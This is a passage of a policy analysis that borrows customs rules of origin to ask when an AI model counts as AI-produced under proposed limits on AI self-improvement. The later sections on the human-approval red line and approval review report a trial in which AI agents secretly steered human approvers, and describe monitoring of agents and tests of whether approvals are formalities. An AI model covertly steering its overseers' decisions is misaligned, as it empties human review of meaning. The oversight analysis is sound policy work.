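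Customs still uses the older approach. Soon after the 2023 decision, officials considered actuators assembled in Mexico around Chinese motors and found that the motors' predetermined use had not changed. They said that Cyber Power "did not overrule" the earlier tests, according to Trade Law Daily (2023). In *CBP's recent ruling concerning "country of origin" suggests the Energizer Battery decision*, Abad and Hok (2023) concluded that Energizer had lasting effects.

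A ruling of July 2026 seems to point the other way. A manufacturer in Mexico makes two subassemblies for a Philips ultrasound system, and Philips combines them with other components and programs the system in the United States. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Rules on Origin of Ultrasound System*, Customs ruled that the system was a US product because it could produce diagnostic images only after that work. Energizer had similarly argued that its parts could not work as a flashlight before assembly, and it lost. The programming and the complexity of a medical scanner may each help explain the difference, but an importer could not have been sure of either in advance.

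Importers can reduce the uncertainty by asking for a ruling, but the answer can take more than a year. Philips asked for one in April 2025 and waited 15 months, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *U.S. Government Procurement; Title III, Trade Agreements Act of 1979* (2026). A company that asked about network equipment in October 2014 waited nearly 19 months. An AI developer could train and replace several models in that time. If a ban carried criminal penalties, as Khanna's planned bill would for some conduct, a vague test with slow rulings would be hard to defend.

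A statute on AI self-improvement should state what it is meant to prevent, since judges applying a flexible test will probably rely on that statement. Gordon asked both sides to argue from the purpose of the law and concluded that the special tariffs were meant to encourage moving production out of China. Barnett rejected a more lenient definition of simple assembly from the North American trade agreement because that agreement had a different purpose.

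### Where software comes from

Customs has applied the test more predictably to software. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into object code that a computer can run. A software build includes this step and the work of fitting the pieces together. In June 2012 officials advised that software originates where the build takes place, according to JD Supra's *Country of Origin for Computer Software*.

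The clearest example is U.S. Customs and Border Protection's ruling HQ H268858, *U.S. Government Procurement; Country of Origin of Data Protection Software; Substantial Transformation* (2016). A Malaysian company, e-Lock, wrote the source code for four security products in Malaysia and compiled it in the United States. Customs found that the name had changed from source code to object code, the character from computer code to finished software, and the use from instructions to an executable program, so all four were US products. The same reasoning would presumably have made them Malaysian if e-Lock had compiled the same code in Malaysia.

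People do very little in the step that decides where software originates. At e-Lock, an engineer signed in to a server and started a "build" action, and the server fetched the latest code and compiled it. Engineers also fixed errors and tested the result. In a 2025 ruling on Unifyia's software, U.S. Customs and Border Protection described a US team that authorised the transfer of source code to a system that "automatically converts" it. Programmers had developed the source code in India, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Rules on Origin of Software* reports that the finished product was American.

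Hours spent writing code count for little in deciding where software originates. In a 2013 ruling on AvePoint's DocAve software, U.S. Customs and Border Protection noted the company's estimate that programming the source code took 25 percent of all development hours, with 20 of those 25 percentage points in China. Customs still found that the software originated in the United States, where the software build took place. According to Steptoe, it regarded the separate modules as "components" that could not yet run. About two-thirds of the total hours were American, which makes the result less surprising, but Customs assumed the company's estimates were correct without supporting documents.

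Software can also change the origin of the hardware it runs on. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *U.S. Government Procurement; Country of Origin Marking; Network Transceivers* (2016) covers two scenarios involving transceivers, devices that send and receive data on computer networks. In the first, an importer buys blank transceivers from Asia and loads US-developed software that makes them work. In the second, it buys working transceivers and replaces their generic program with its own. Programming greatly increases the value of the devices in both scenarios, but only the blank ones become US products. The working ones keep their Asian origin because the new software would only "customize" their compatibility (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2016).

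Officials took a similar view of a visitor-management system in 2017. Its scanners and printers already worked when they arrived, and adding software for a specific use did not change their basic function, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software Application Insufficient to Substantially Transform Existing Hardware Components* (2017).

### Does fine-tuning make a new model?

The transceivers are probably the closest customs precedent for fine-tuning. A new name is no help, because a developer can easily rename a model. Changed weights are also weak evidence, since heat treatment altered the metal throughout the parts in National Hand Tool and the judge still required a change in the article itself. A regulator would have to look at what the model can do and what people use it for.

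| Change | Closest customs decision | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A raw pretrained model that mostly continues text becomes an assistant that follows instructions | Blank transceiver | Probably a new model |
| A working assistant learns one company's house style | Working transceiver | Same model |
| A general model becomes a specialist in reading X-rays | Galvanised steel or working transceiver | Depends on whether users could substitute one for the other |
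| A working assistant gets better at most of what it already did | Heat-treated tool parts | Probably the same model |
| A developer trains a model from scratch on an older model's answers | Cloth into pillowcases | New model |

The fourth row is a serious problem for a law on self-improvement, because a model can become much more capable while keeping the same character and use. The invented model whose score rises from 60 to 70 would probably count as the same article, so a regulator might never ask who produced the gain. The X-ray specialist, by contrast, could count as new even if it were worse than its predecessor at everything else.

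Reasonable officials could disagree even about the first row. Developers pretrain a model in order to train it further, so a regulator who followed Energizer could say that post-training only completes a predetermined plan. Gordon would reply that every stage of development has an intended next stage. The EU avoids some of this disagreement by looking at how much computing power went into modifying a model.

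For a drafter who wants to keep the test, the substitution measure from Ferrostaal is the best part to borrow. If the old model completes 5 percent of a set of research tasks and the new one completes 60 percent, the two are not interchangeable for research, even though both are chatbots. Measuring substitution would turn a vague question about character into one an evaluator can test, provided that the law names the use that matters.

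### When people order the last step

Suppose AI agents write a developer's training code, generate most of its data and work out the recipe. A researcher reads a two-page summary and approves the training run, which occupies the chips for six weeks. The resulting weights differ in name, character and use from the text files that went into them, so the training run is the last substantial transformation, as the build was for e-Lock.

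A drafter who replaced "in which country?" with "by people or by AI?" would have to say who carried out the training run. If ordering the run is enough, the model is human-made, and training turns AI-written material into a human product. If the regulator looks at what executed the run, the answer is always a machine, even for models that people built before AI systems could help. If an AI agent starts the run, a model that people designed in every detail could count as AI-made. None of these answers depends on how much of the research AI did.

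The analogy between training a model and building software is also loose. A compiler turns source code into the product, and training turns data into weights. The training code is a tool in that process, so it resembles the compiler more than the source code. The software rulings fit better when AI writes part of a chatbot's ordinary software, such as its search tool. If the rulings were applied literally, that code would count as human-made when a human engineer compiled it.

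Assigning origin by the *last* transformation makes the problem worse because it excludes earlier history by design. The cloth's origin stops mattering once someone sews it into a pillowcase. If a final stage of human-made training counted as a transformation, the rule would hide an AI-built model's past, much as the rule for remanufactured goods would.

### Finding who brought the change about

Customs officials can avoid deciding authorship because they want to know where a change happened. In the e-Lock ruling, the engineer who started the build and the server that compiled the software were both on the American side of the process, so Customs never had to choose between them. In Cyber Power, engineers in Taiwan wrote the firmware and a Taiwanese parent company owned the factory, but the parts became a working device in the Philippines. The transceiver ruling also shows that authorship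 does not settle origin, since the software was American in both scenarios but only one produced an American device.

Countries are also easier to separate than contributors. A factory is in one country, and a shipment leaves one country before it enters another. But a researcher and an AI system can work on the same experiment at the same time, each changing what the other does next. Knowing that a gain appeared during post-training is therefore not enough to tell which of them was responsible.

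The test could still help a regulator narrow the search. Suppose the predecessor scored 60, and the new model scores 62 after pretraining and 70 after post-training. Most of the gain appeared in post-training, so investigators should start with who wrote the post-training tasks, who chose the method and who designed the scoring. Because the stages interact, a change in pretraining may raise the score only at a later stage, so the test would not by itself assign credit.

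The courts' scepticism about minor operations is also worth borrowing. Approving a run resembles putting the last screws into a flashlight, and a statute could provide that ordering, launching or monitoring a run does not by itself make the result human work. But the drafter should leave out Barnett's use of time taken as evidence of simplicity. Seven minutes of work suggested a simple task because the workers were human, whereas an AI agent may write and test complicated training software in that time.

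## Testing by change of category or by named process

Trade negotiators often avoid disputes over substantial transformation by listing the changes or operations that qualify. Under a tariff-shift rule, a good originates where processing moved it into a different customs category from its foreign inputs. Under a process rule, it originates where a factory carried out a named operation, such as spinning yarn. A customs officer can apply either rule without deciding whether the processing created a new article. A tariff-shift rule copied into AI law would not help, because every training run turns data into weights and so would pass. A list of research operations would work better if someone kept it up to date.

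### How the Harmonized System numbers goods

The Harmonized System gives every product a six-digit number. The first two digits identify the chapter, the first four the heading and all six the subheading, as Malkawi and El-Shafie explain in *The Design and Operation of Rules of Origin* (2019). The system has 97 chapters and more than 5,000 product descriptions, which generally run from crude products to more processed ones. For example, chapter 09 includes coffee, tea and spices. Heading 0901 covers coffee, subheading 0901.11 covers ordinary unroasted beans, and 0901.21 covers the same beans after roasting.

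A tariff-shift rule specifies how much the tariff classification must change. Under a chapter-level rule, every foreign input must come from a different chapter than the finished good. A heading-level rule requires only a different heading, and a subheading-level rule requires only a different subheading.

Suppose a Mexican bakery makes bread from Turkish flour and wants to sell it in the United States at the lower tariff. Wheat flour falls under heading 1101 and bread under heading 1905. US trade agreements commonly require a change to heading 1905 from any other chapter. The flour is in chapter 11, the yeast in chapter 21 and the salt in chapter 25, so the bread qualifies. If the bakery imported frozen dough and only baked it, the bread would fail, because bread dough is also in chapter 19.

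| Foreign input | Finished good | Chapter rule | Heading rule | Subheading rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour (1101) | Bread (1905) | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Bread dough (1901) | Bread (1905) | Fails | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Paperboard sheet (4823) | Matchbox (4819) | Fails | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Unroasted coffee (0901.11) | Roasted coffee (0901.21) | Fails | Fails | Qualifies |

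In Malkawi and El-Shafie's example, a producer in the United Arab Emirates makes a matchbox by cutting, folding and printing a Moroccan sheet. Under the rule for matchboxes, a change of tariff heading confers origin, so the box originates in the Emirates.

Negotiators can also exclude particular inputs. Older European agreements did not allow foreign chapter 11 materials in bread, so bread made from imported flour did not qualify, presumably because Europe has its own millers and wheat farmers.

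### Why negotiators like tariff shifts

Importers already have to classify goods to find out what duty they owe, so a tariff-shift rule adds little work. The producer needs to know only the category of each foreign input and of the finished good, and does not have to divide factory overheads between products, as a value share can require. The bakery can also look up the answer before it buys an oven, whereas Philips had to wait for a customs ruling.

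A change-of-category test depends on a tariff list designed mainly for charging duties and collecting trade statistics, so the distance between two categories is a poor guide to how much work it takes to get from one to the other. Energizer's flashlight falls under heading 8513, while switches are in 8536, wire is in 8544 and screws are in 7318. A rule requiring a change of heading would treat seven minutes of assembly in Vermont as enough for all of those parts. Roasting changes a coffee bean far more but moves it only between subheadings, so it would not satisfy the rule.

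Negotiators correct for this product by product, which makes the rules long. Malkawi and El-Shafie count 13 pages of general origin rules in the Greater Arab Free Trade Area and about 100 pages of detailed ones. They also find the agreement's tariff-shift rule too strict, because in most cases a single part that stays in the same category disqualifies the whole product. They suggest a de minimis threshold for such parts, which many other agreements already have.

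### Naming the operation that counts

Clothing rules in US trade agreements are usually "yarn-forward". For a cotton shirt to qualify under the USMCA, the cotton can generally come from anywhere, but spinning, weaving, cutting and sewing must all happen in North America. If a mill in Honduras spins the yarn, the shirt doesn't qualify, even if everything else happens in Mexico. Drafters write most of this as a tariff shift that excludes foreign yarn and cloth, then add a requirement to cut and sew the garment in the region. The rule is openly meant to keep work for the region's spinning and weaving mills.

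China has treated wafer fabrication as the step that determines a computer chip's origin. A chip is designed, fabricated on a silicon wafer, and packaged, often in three different countries. In April 2025, while China and the United States were raising tariffs on each other, the China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers to declare the place of wafer fabrication as the origin, whether or not the chip was already packaged. It based this on the test in China's customs rules that assigns origin by a change of tariff heading. Fabrication turns a wafer into an integrated circuit under heading 8542, and packaging does not change the heading.

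A chip designed in California and made in Taiwan is therefore Taiwanese, while one made in Texas is American even if it is packaged in Malaysia. The place of design does not affect the chip's origin, and the same is true of a 3D-printed part.

### Every training run changes the category

Suppose a statute put data, code and weights in separate categories and assigned a model to whoever caused the change from one category to another. Pretraining would always count as a change because it turns data and code into weights, whether people built the model without AI or an AI system built it by itself. Fine-tuning would never count because it starts and ends with weights, even if AI did all the work and doubled the model's score.

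Finer categories would help only a little. A regulator could sort weights by the share of research tasks the model completes, say in bands of 10 percentage points, and treat a move to a higher band as a change of category. That would flag a capability gain worth investigating, but, like the substantial transformation test, it would not show whether people or AI produced the gain.

### A list of research operations

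A process rule looks more promising because it can name the work that lawmakers care about. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model building into research and engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a much finer list. Named after a US database of occupations and their tasks, it sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories. The tasks include monitoring training runs and deciding whether to use a new post-training method at larger scale.

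Sixty operations are too many for an origin test that a developer has to apply to every project. Four operations cover most of what the proposed limits on self-improvement address.

| Operation | People perform it when | AI performs it when |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | A researcher decides to test whether cleaner maths data helps | An AI system proposes the project and a manager accepts it |
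| Designing the experiment | A researcher picks the comparison and the measure | An AI system picks them after a one-line request |
| Running it | Engineers launch the jobs and fix failures | AI agents launch the jobs and fix failures |
| Deciding what enters the training run | Researchers weigh the results and select the changes | An AI system recommends a package and a person signs it off |

A drafter then has to say which operations AI may perform before the gain counts as AI-produced. A rule modelled on yarn-forward would require people to perform every operation from the design of the experiment onwards. Leading developers would probably fail it immediately. Some staff at these companies now delegate all their coding to AI systems, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*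 (2026) that AI agents designed every experiment in one Anthropic project, and that people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

A rule closer to the Chinese position on chips would name only the operations that matter most. A gain could count as AI-produced if AI systems chose the question or decided what entered the training run. Using AI to design and run experiments would not be enough. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, find that people still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Most current gains would therefore count as human-made under this rule.

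Whether that result is acceptable depends on the law's aim. If lawmakers want to keep people in charge of what gets built, the rule draws the line in a sensible place, and developers can tell when they are about to cross it. If lawmakers want to limit the speed of progress, the rule is too lenient, because METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI even though people still direct the work.

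### Published scales of AI involvement

The list also needs a way to decide who performed an operation when people and AI shared it. Epoch AI's rubric runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work, but a person directs it closely and makes the decisions. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. A statute could attribute an operation to AI at level 4 or above. If an AI system suggests ten questions and a researcher picks one, the operation might still be at level 3, but if the system makes a single recommendation and a manager accepts it, the operation would be at level 4.

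Other scales use similar numbers for different things. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, rates the work on that project from L1 to L5. At L4, an AI system works independently within objectives that people set, and at L5 it also identifies the objectives. In the contributors' assessments, experimentation and deployment reached L4, while the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at L2. These differences support naming operations separately, because one grade for the whole project would hide the difference between routine work and design.

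*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) rates autonomy from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene in the scientific process, separately from the quality and importance of the results. This separation is useful for an origin test because a bad idea from an AI system still originates with AI. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses levels L0 to L4, based on who controls the workflow, carries out the tasks and has authority to validate the results. Work that AI executes and people verify is only L2 on that scale, but could be level 4 on Epoch AI's.

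*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* instead classifies AI systems by how many times they speed up research labour, so a "3x AI" triples the speed of that labour. This measure is closer to what a waiting period or speed limit is meant to control, but it does not identify who performed any particular operation. A system could speed up research greatly while people made every important choice. Because so many scales are in use, a statute that refers to "level 4" should define the term.

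### The human-approval red line

The best-known rule of this kind is simpler than any of these scales. In March 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, met in Beijing and called for a red line: no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Their statement did not explain what would count as approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues took up the problem in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, and acknowledged that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

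The red line requires both human approval and human assistance. If an AI system did all the research and a person only signed the final form, there would be approval but arguably no assistance. At Epoch AI's level 4, a person supervises, corrects and approves the work, so both conditions seem to be met. The red line would therefore fall somewhere near level 5, whereas the list above would treat a gain as AI-produced at level 4 if an AI system chose the question.

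Read literally, the words "should be able to" in the red line would forbid a system that could improve itself without permission, even if it never had. A list of operations covers only what a developer's AI systems did. An origin test can't settle whether a system has this ability, because an unused ability has not yet produced a gain.

Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds for the red line instead of a test of authorship, and call them "communication tools, not triggers for action". A company passes one threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. It passes the other when AI agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little computing power and no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

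The paper's proposed safeguards give more guidance on approval. They include recommendations that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and that they not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. By that standard, approval from someone who could not explain the training run would be worth little. This is stricter than requiring a signature, but harder to check. The paper also recommends tools to detect AI agents misusing computing power, rapid disclosure of catastrophic risks to the developer's home government, and security strong enough to prevent theft of critical software.

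People also cannot approve every action. Anthropic's automated monitors analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and people reviewed about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A workable rule would reserve a short list of decisions for people. Pistillo and colleagues suggest candidates such as starting a costly pretraining run, scaling up experiments, choosing which version of a model to develop further, deploying a model internally and weakening oversight of AI agents. They say companies have not made clear which decisions they will always leave to people.

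Even those approvals could involve little real review. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly favouring. They propose that companies mix deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and report how many the human approvers reject. If an approver rejected 2 out of 20, a regulator would have good reason to treat that person's other approvals as formalities. The measure would also give some substance to the phrase "without human review" in the Whitesides bill. People who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so the results would probably make the company's review look better than it is.

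### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the nearest thing to a working measure, an R&D Automation Index that uses Epoch AI's scale, with levels labelled AL0 to AL5. In August, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (work at AL4), up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above. No measured area was at AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, work out a solution, test it and deploy it without human involvement.

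Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Such records can show how a project unfolded, but they were not written to establish who had an idea, and they would miss unrecorded conversations. Anthropic has acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An index that feeds into a ban would need outside raters. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

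The index would still make a poor origin test by itself, because it covers work across the company, while an origin test has to reach a conclusion about a particular gain. In a company with 100 lines of research, a figure of 26 percent could mean that AI leads about a quarter of the tasks in each line, with people making decisions throughout. It could also mean that AI leads every task in 26 lines and none in the other 74, in which case people would only be supervising those 26. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads everything.

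The index also gives little information about which work mattered, because it does not single out the idea behind most of a gain. A drafter could still use its ratings as evidence under the list by looking up the project's automation levels for choosing the question and deciding what entered the training run. That would require records for individual projects, which companies don't now publish. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels, according to Pistillo and colleagues. OpenAI uses the same list of tasks as Anthropic but reports how often its agents succeed at each type of task, not automation levels, so the two companies' figures can't be compared.

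### When the list goes stale

Customs lists also go out of date. Governments revise the Harmonized System every five or six years, and 3D printers did not get a separate heading until 2022. Process rules can become outdated too. A rule that assigns a chip's origin to the place where its wafer was made gives no obvious result when a manufacturer combines pieces of wafers from two countries in one package, as in many modern processors.

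AI research changes much faster than that. The jump in Anthropic's index took only six months. Employees' work also changed over roughly the same period. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 percent of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent by spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. A list from 2024 might not have included this work, yet a person who directs a group of agents may now influence the next model more than the person who writes its code. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, similarly criticizes figures for the fraction of work done by AI, because having AI changes what work a company does.

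Epoch AI warns that its list could miss important work if future AI systems make progress in ways that do not resemble human research. For example, it says AI systems may not need to write memos summarising results if they can communicate with each other in other ways. If a statute listed memo-writing, a company could satisfy the rule by having people write memos that nobody used.

The four operations above would also be vulnerable. Suppose an AI system generates 4,000 mixtures of training data, trains a small model on each, and automatically uses the best mixture in the final run. Choosing the question, designing the experiment and running it have become one continuous search, and the system uses a score to select what enters the training run. The most important human decision may have been how to calculate that score, which isn't one of the four operations. A developer could therefore argue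 that people made the only real choice, while a regulator could argue that AI performed all four.

Drafters can reduce the problem by defining operations according to their effect on the model. "Deciding what enters the training run" would then include setting any score or rule that makes the decision automatically. The statute could let an agency revise the list every six months, because the pace of Harmonized System updates would be far too slow. For operations not yet on the list, a default rule could attribute the work to AI if an AI system performed it and it changed the next model. This rule would be hard to avoid but less predictable than the list, so criminal penalties should probably apply only to operations that were listed when the work began.

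## Testing by share of value

A list of research operations goes out of date when the research changes. A percentage test lasts longer because it measures how much of a product came from each source without naming the work. Under a value-share test, which trade agreements call regional value content, a good qualifies if enough of its price or cost comes from inside the agreement's territory. The equivalent rule for models would count a model as AI-produced when AI assistance makes up more than, say, half of it. The hard part is deciding what total to measure that share against.

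### Three formulas and one lamp

Suppose a Mexican factory makes a desk lamp and sells it for $100.

| Part of the price | Amount |
|---|---|
| Parts from outside North America | $40 |
| Parts from North America | $20 |
| Factory labour and overhead | $15 |
| Marketing, royalties, shipping and packing | $10 |
| Profit | $15 |

The transaction value method subtracts the value of the non-originating materials from the price and divides the result by the price. A lamp priced at $100 that contains $40 of non-originating materials has a share of (100 − 40) ÷ 100, or 60 percent.

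The net cost method does the same calculation with the producer's costs. The Government of Canada's *CUSMA Rules of Origin Regulations* (2020) define net cost as total cost minus sales promotion, marketing and after-sales service, royalties, shipping and packing, and interest above a set limit. The lamp's net cost is $75, so its share is (75 − 40) ÷ 75, or 46.7 percent.

The build-up method instead divides the value of the originating materials by the price, which gives 20 ÷ 100, or 20 percent. The USMCA does not offer this method, but some other US trade agreements do, including the one with South Korea.

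Negotiators set different thresholds for the three methods, often 60 percent for transaction value, 50 percent for net cost and 35 percent for build-up. At those thresholds, the lamp passes the first test and fails the other two. The first two methods count everything except foreign parts as regional, while build-up counts only local parts and leaves out the factory's own labour. Transaction value also includes profit, so if the lamp becomes fashionable and its price rises to $125, its share under that method rises to 68 percent even if nothing changes in the factory.

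The net cost calculation excludes royalties but includes payments for research and development services performed in the region. If the lamp factory paid a Toronto laboratory $5 per lamp for research, net cost would rise to $80 and the share to exactly 50 percent, enough to qualify. If it instead paid the same laboratory a $5 royalty on a finished design, the share would stay at 46.7 percent.

Traders can usually choose between the two USMCA methods, but their ability to switch is limited. If customs officials adjust the price or the value of a material during a check, a trader who used transaction value can switch to net cost, normally within 30 days. A trader who fails under net cost cannot switch to transaction value. A producer can also average its net costs over a month, three months, six months or a financial year, but must keep to the period it chooses. If it used estimates, it must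 compare them with actual costs at the end of the year. A law on models should probably adopt all of these limits, because a developer that could pick its measure after seeing the results would pick the one with the smallest AI share.

### The same formulas on a model

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a new model. Researchers and engineers cost $25 million, and running AI systems that write code, propose experiments and generate training data costs $15 million. The other $60 million goes on chips, electricity and buildings for the training run and the experiments.

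| Method | Calculation | Human share | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the AI work, call the rest human | (100 − 15) ÷ 100 | 85% | 15% |
| Count only the people, call the rest AI | 25 ÷ 100 | 25% | 75% |
| Leave out chips, electricity and buildings | 25 ÷ (25 + 15) | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The first method corresponds to transaction value or net cost, and the second to build-up. They give different results because the largest expense is neither human nor AI work, and each method assigns it to a different side. Trade negotiators can accept this because they set the threshold to suit the method. A legislature that wrote "more than half" without specifying the method would leave that choice, the most important one, to the developer's accountants.

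The third method seems best because chips and electricity resemble the energy and machinery that customs rules treat as neutral. It also makes the percentage easier to explain, as a comparison between the work AI did and the work people did.

A test by share of value also needs a rule for work that nobody can trace. In the USMCA formulas, materials of undetermined origin count as non-originating, which gives a producer a reason to keep records. The same default for models would count unlabelled code or data as AI work. Without this default, a developer under a ban would do better to keep no records.

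### The 75 percent rule for cars

Under the USMCA, a passenger car must reach 75 percent regional value content, measured by net cost, to get the lower tariff. The threshold was 62.5 percent under NAFTA, which the USMCA replaced (Mondaq, *Let Them Roll*).

The negotiators also set other requirements. Core parts such as the engine, transmission, body and steering system must qualify as originating in their own right. At least 70 percent by value of the steel and aluminium that the carmaker buys must originate in North America. The high-wage labour requirement, 40 percent for passenger cars, also applies. A carmaker that claims the credit for research spending at company level must include every USMCA country where it has such spending, according to the eCFR, so it can't leave out a country that would lower its score.

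Each requirement has its own denominator: the car's cost, the cost of the core parts, the purchases of metal, or the cost of labour. Together they stop a carmaker from reaching 75 percent in a way the negotiators didn't want, such as with a lot of cheap assembly and an imported engine. Similarly, a model could pass a cost test because its developer employs many people, even though its recipe came entirely from AI. A drafter could cap the overall AI share and separately require people to choose the research questions.

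### The roll-up dispute

A carmaker buys parts from suppliers, who buy parts from other suppliers. To calculate the originating share of the car's value exactly, the carmaker would have to trace foreign content through every layer. Roll-up avoids this by letting the carmaker count a part as wholly originating once it passes its own test, ignoring any foreign material inside it. Under the Canadian regulations, this applies to parts from other producers and to parts that a producer makes itself and designates as intermediate materials.

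The USMCA has special methods for deciding whether a car's core parts originate, and they are easier to pass than the ordinary calculation. One counts only certain listed components as possible foreign content. Another lets a carmaker treat all its core parts as a single part. The United States disagreed with Canada and Mexico about whether roll-up applies to core parts that qualify by these methods when the carmaker calculates the share for the whole car.

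An invented example shows why the parties cared. A car has a net cost of $30,000, half of it in core parts, which also need a regional share of 75 percent to qualify. Those parts contain $4,500 of foreign materials, so their regional share is 70 percent by the ordinary method and they fail. The other method counts only the foreign materials on the special list, which come to $3,600, so the share is 76 percent and they pass. The rest of the car contains $4,000 of foreign parts.

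| | Foreign content counted | Car's regional share | Result at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reading | $4,500 + $4,000 = $8,500 | 71.7% | Fails |
| Canadian and Mexican reading | $4,000 | 86.7% | Passes |

The United States argued that carmakers could use the alternative methods only for the separate requirement on core parts, and that roll-up did not apply to the results, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Closing Statement* (2022). Canada agreed that the two requirements were separate but argued that a core part that had qualified could carry its status into the calculation for the car. A dispute panel sided with Canada and Mexico in a report dated December 14, 2022, and published the following January. Opportimes' *U.S. loses panel on rules of origin in the automotive industry* (2023) reports that carmakers can treat core parts as originating once they reach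 75 percent by the alternative methods. Mondaq concludes more broadly that "originating" has one meaning throughout the agreement unless the text changes it.

Suppose a law lets a developer report a model as human-made under a simplified method, perhaps to spare small companies some paperwork, and the developer then builds a second model from the first. The panel's approach suggests that the first model would still count as human-made unless the statute provided otherwise, which the drafter might not have intended.

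Roll-up is useful because a carmaker needs to know only whether a part qualifies, so its supplier can keep its costs secret. A developer that starts from another company's published weights may likewise be unable to see how that company used AI, so some form of roll-up between companies may be unavoidable. There is much less reason to allow roll-up within one company, which has the records for its own earlier models.

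### A share that sets the size of a duty

At the USMCA's joint review on July 1, 2026, Canada and Mexico wanted to extend the agreement for another 16 years, but the United States refused (Legal 500, *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review*, 2026). The agreement stays in force until 2036 unless a country withdraws on six months' notice, so the car rules still apply. The three governments will now review it every year. On October 2, USTR opened a consultation for the 2027 review (Schwesig and Scharf, *Managing Tariff Risk As USMCA Enters Annual Review*, 2026), and it will take comments until January 12 (Dautermann, *Foley Automotive Update*, 2026).

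The United States also uses value shares to decide how much of a car's value is subject to a tariff. In March 2025 President Trump put a 25 percent tariff on certain imported cars and car parts. Importers of cars that qualify under the USMCA can document the American content and pay the tariff only on the rest, according to TNOnline's *EUA prorrogam até 1º de março autorizações para tarifas reduzidas a carros*. If a $30,000 car has $12,000 of American content, the tariff is 25 percent of the remaining $18,000, or $4,500 instead of $7,500.

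This calculation has no pass mark for cars, which makes it attractive for models. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days could instead be one day for each percentage point of AI share. Cutting that share from 51 to 49 percent would then shorten a developer's wait by only two days. With a pass mark at 50 percent, the same cut would decide whether the law applied.

The disadvantage is that every model then needs an accurate percentage, even if it is far from any sensible threshold. The paperwork for cars has already strained the Commerce Department. It extended its existing approvals for the reduced tariff from December 1, 2026, to March 1, 2027, because it had many requests and limited staff.

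### The EU's one-third test

The European Commission (2025) has written a share test for AI models, though for a different purpose. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission uses the computing power used for the modification as an indication of such a change, with a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute.

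A company that modifies a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations on the modification. The denominator is the original model's compute alone, so a modification at the threshold equals one third of the original's compute but one quarter of the combined total.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of data. Training on the same extra data takes ten times as much compute for a model ten times larger, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would cover trivial changes to large models and miss big changes to small ones.

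Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifying company can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, a fallback applies:

- For an original model with systemic risk, the line is one third of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10²³ operations, the Commission's indicative threshold for counting as a general-purpose model.

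In the example, the fallback line would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, six times lower than the real one. The gap can be wider for smaller models. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations and doesn't count as a systemic risk, the real line is 2 × 10²⁴ and the fallback is about 3.3 × 10²², sixty times lower. The company that lacks the record therefore faces the stricter test, much like a producer whose materials are of undetermined origin. This is a little unfair to the modifier, since the original developer is withholding the figure.

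A company that crosses the threshold becomes a provider, but it has to document only its modification and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the heavier safety duties. The Commission expects the test to apply to few companies at present, and according to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

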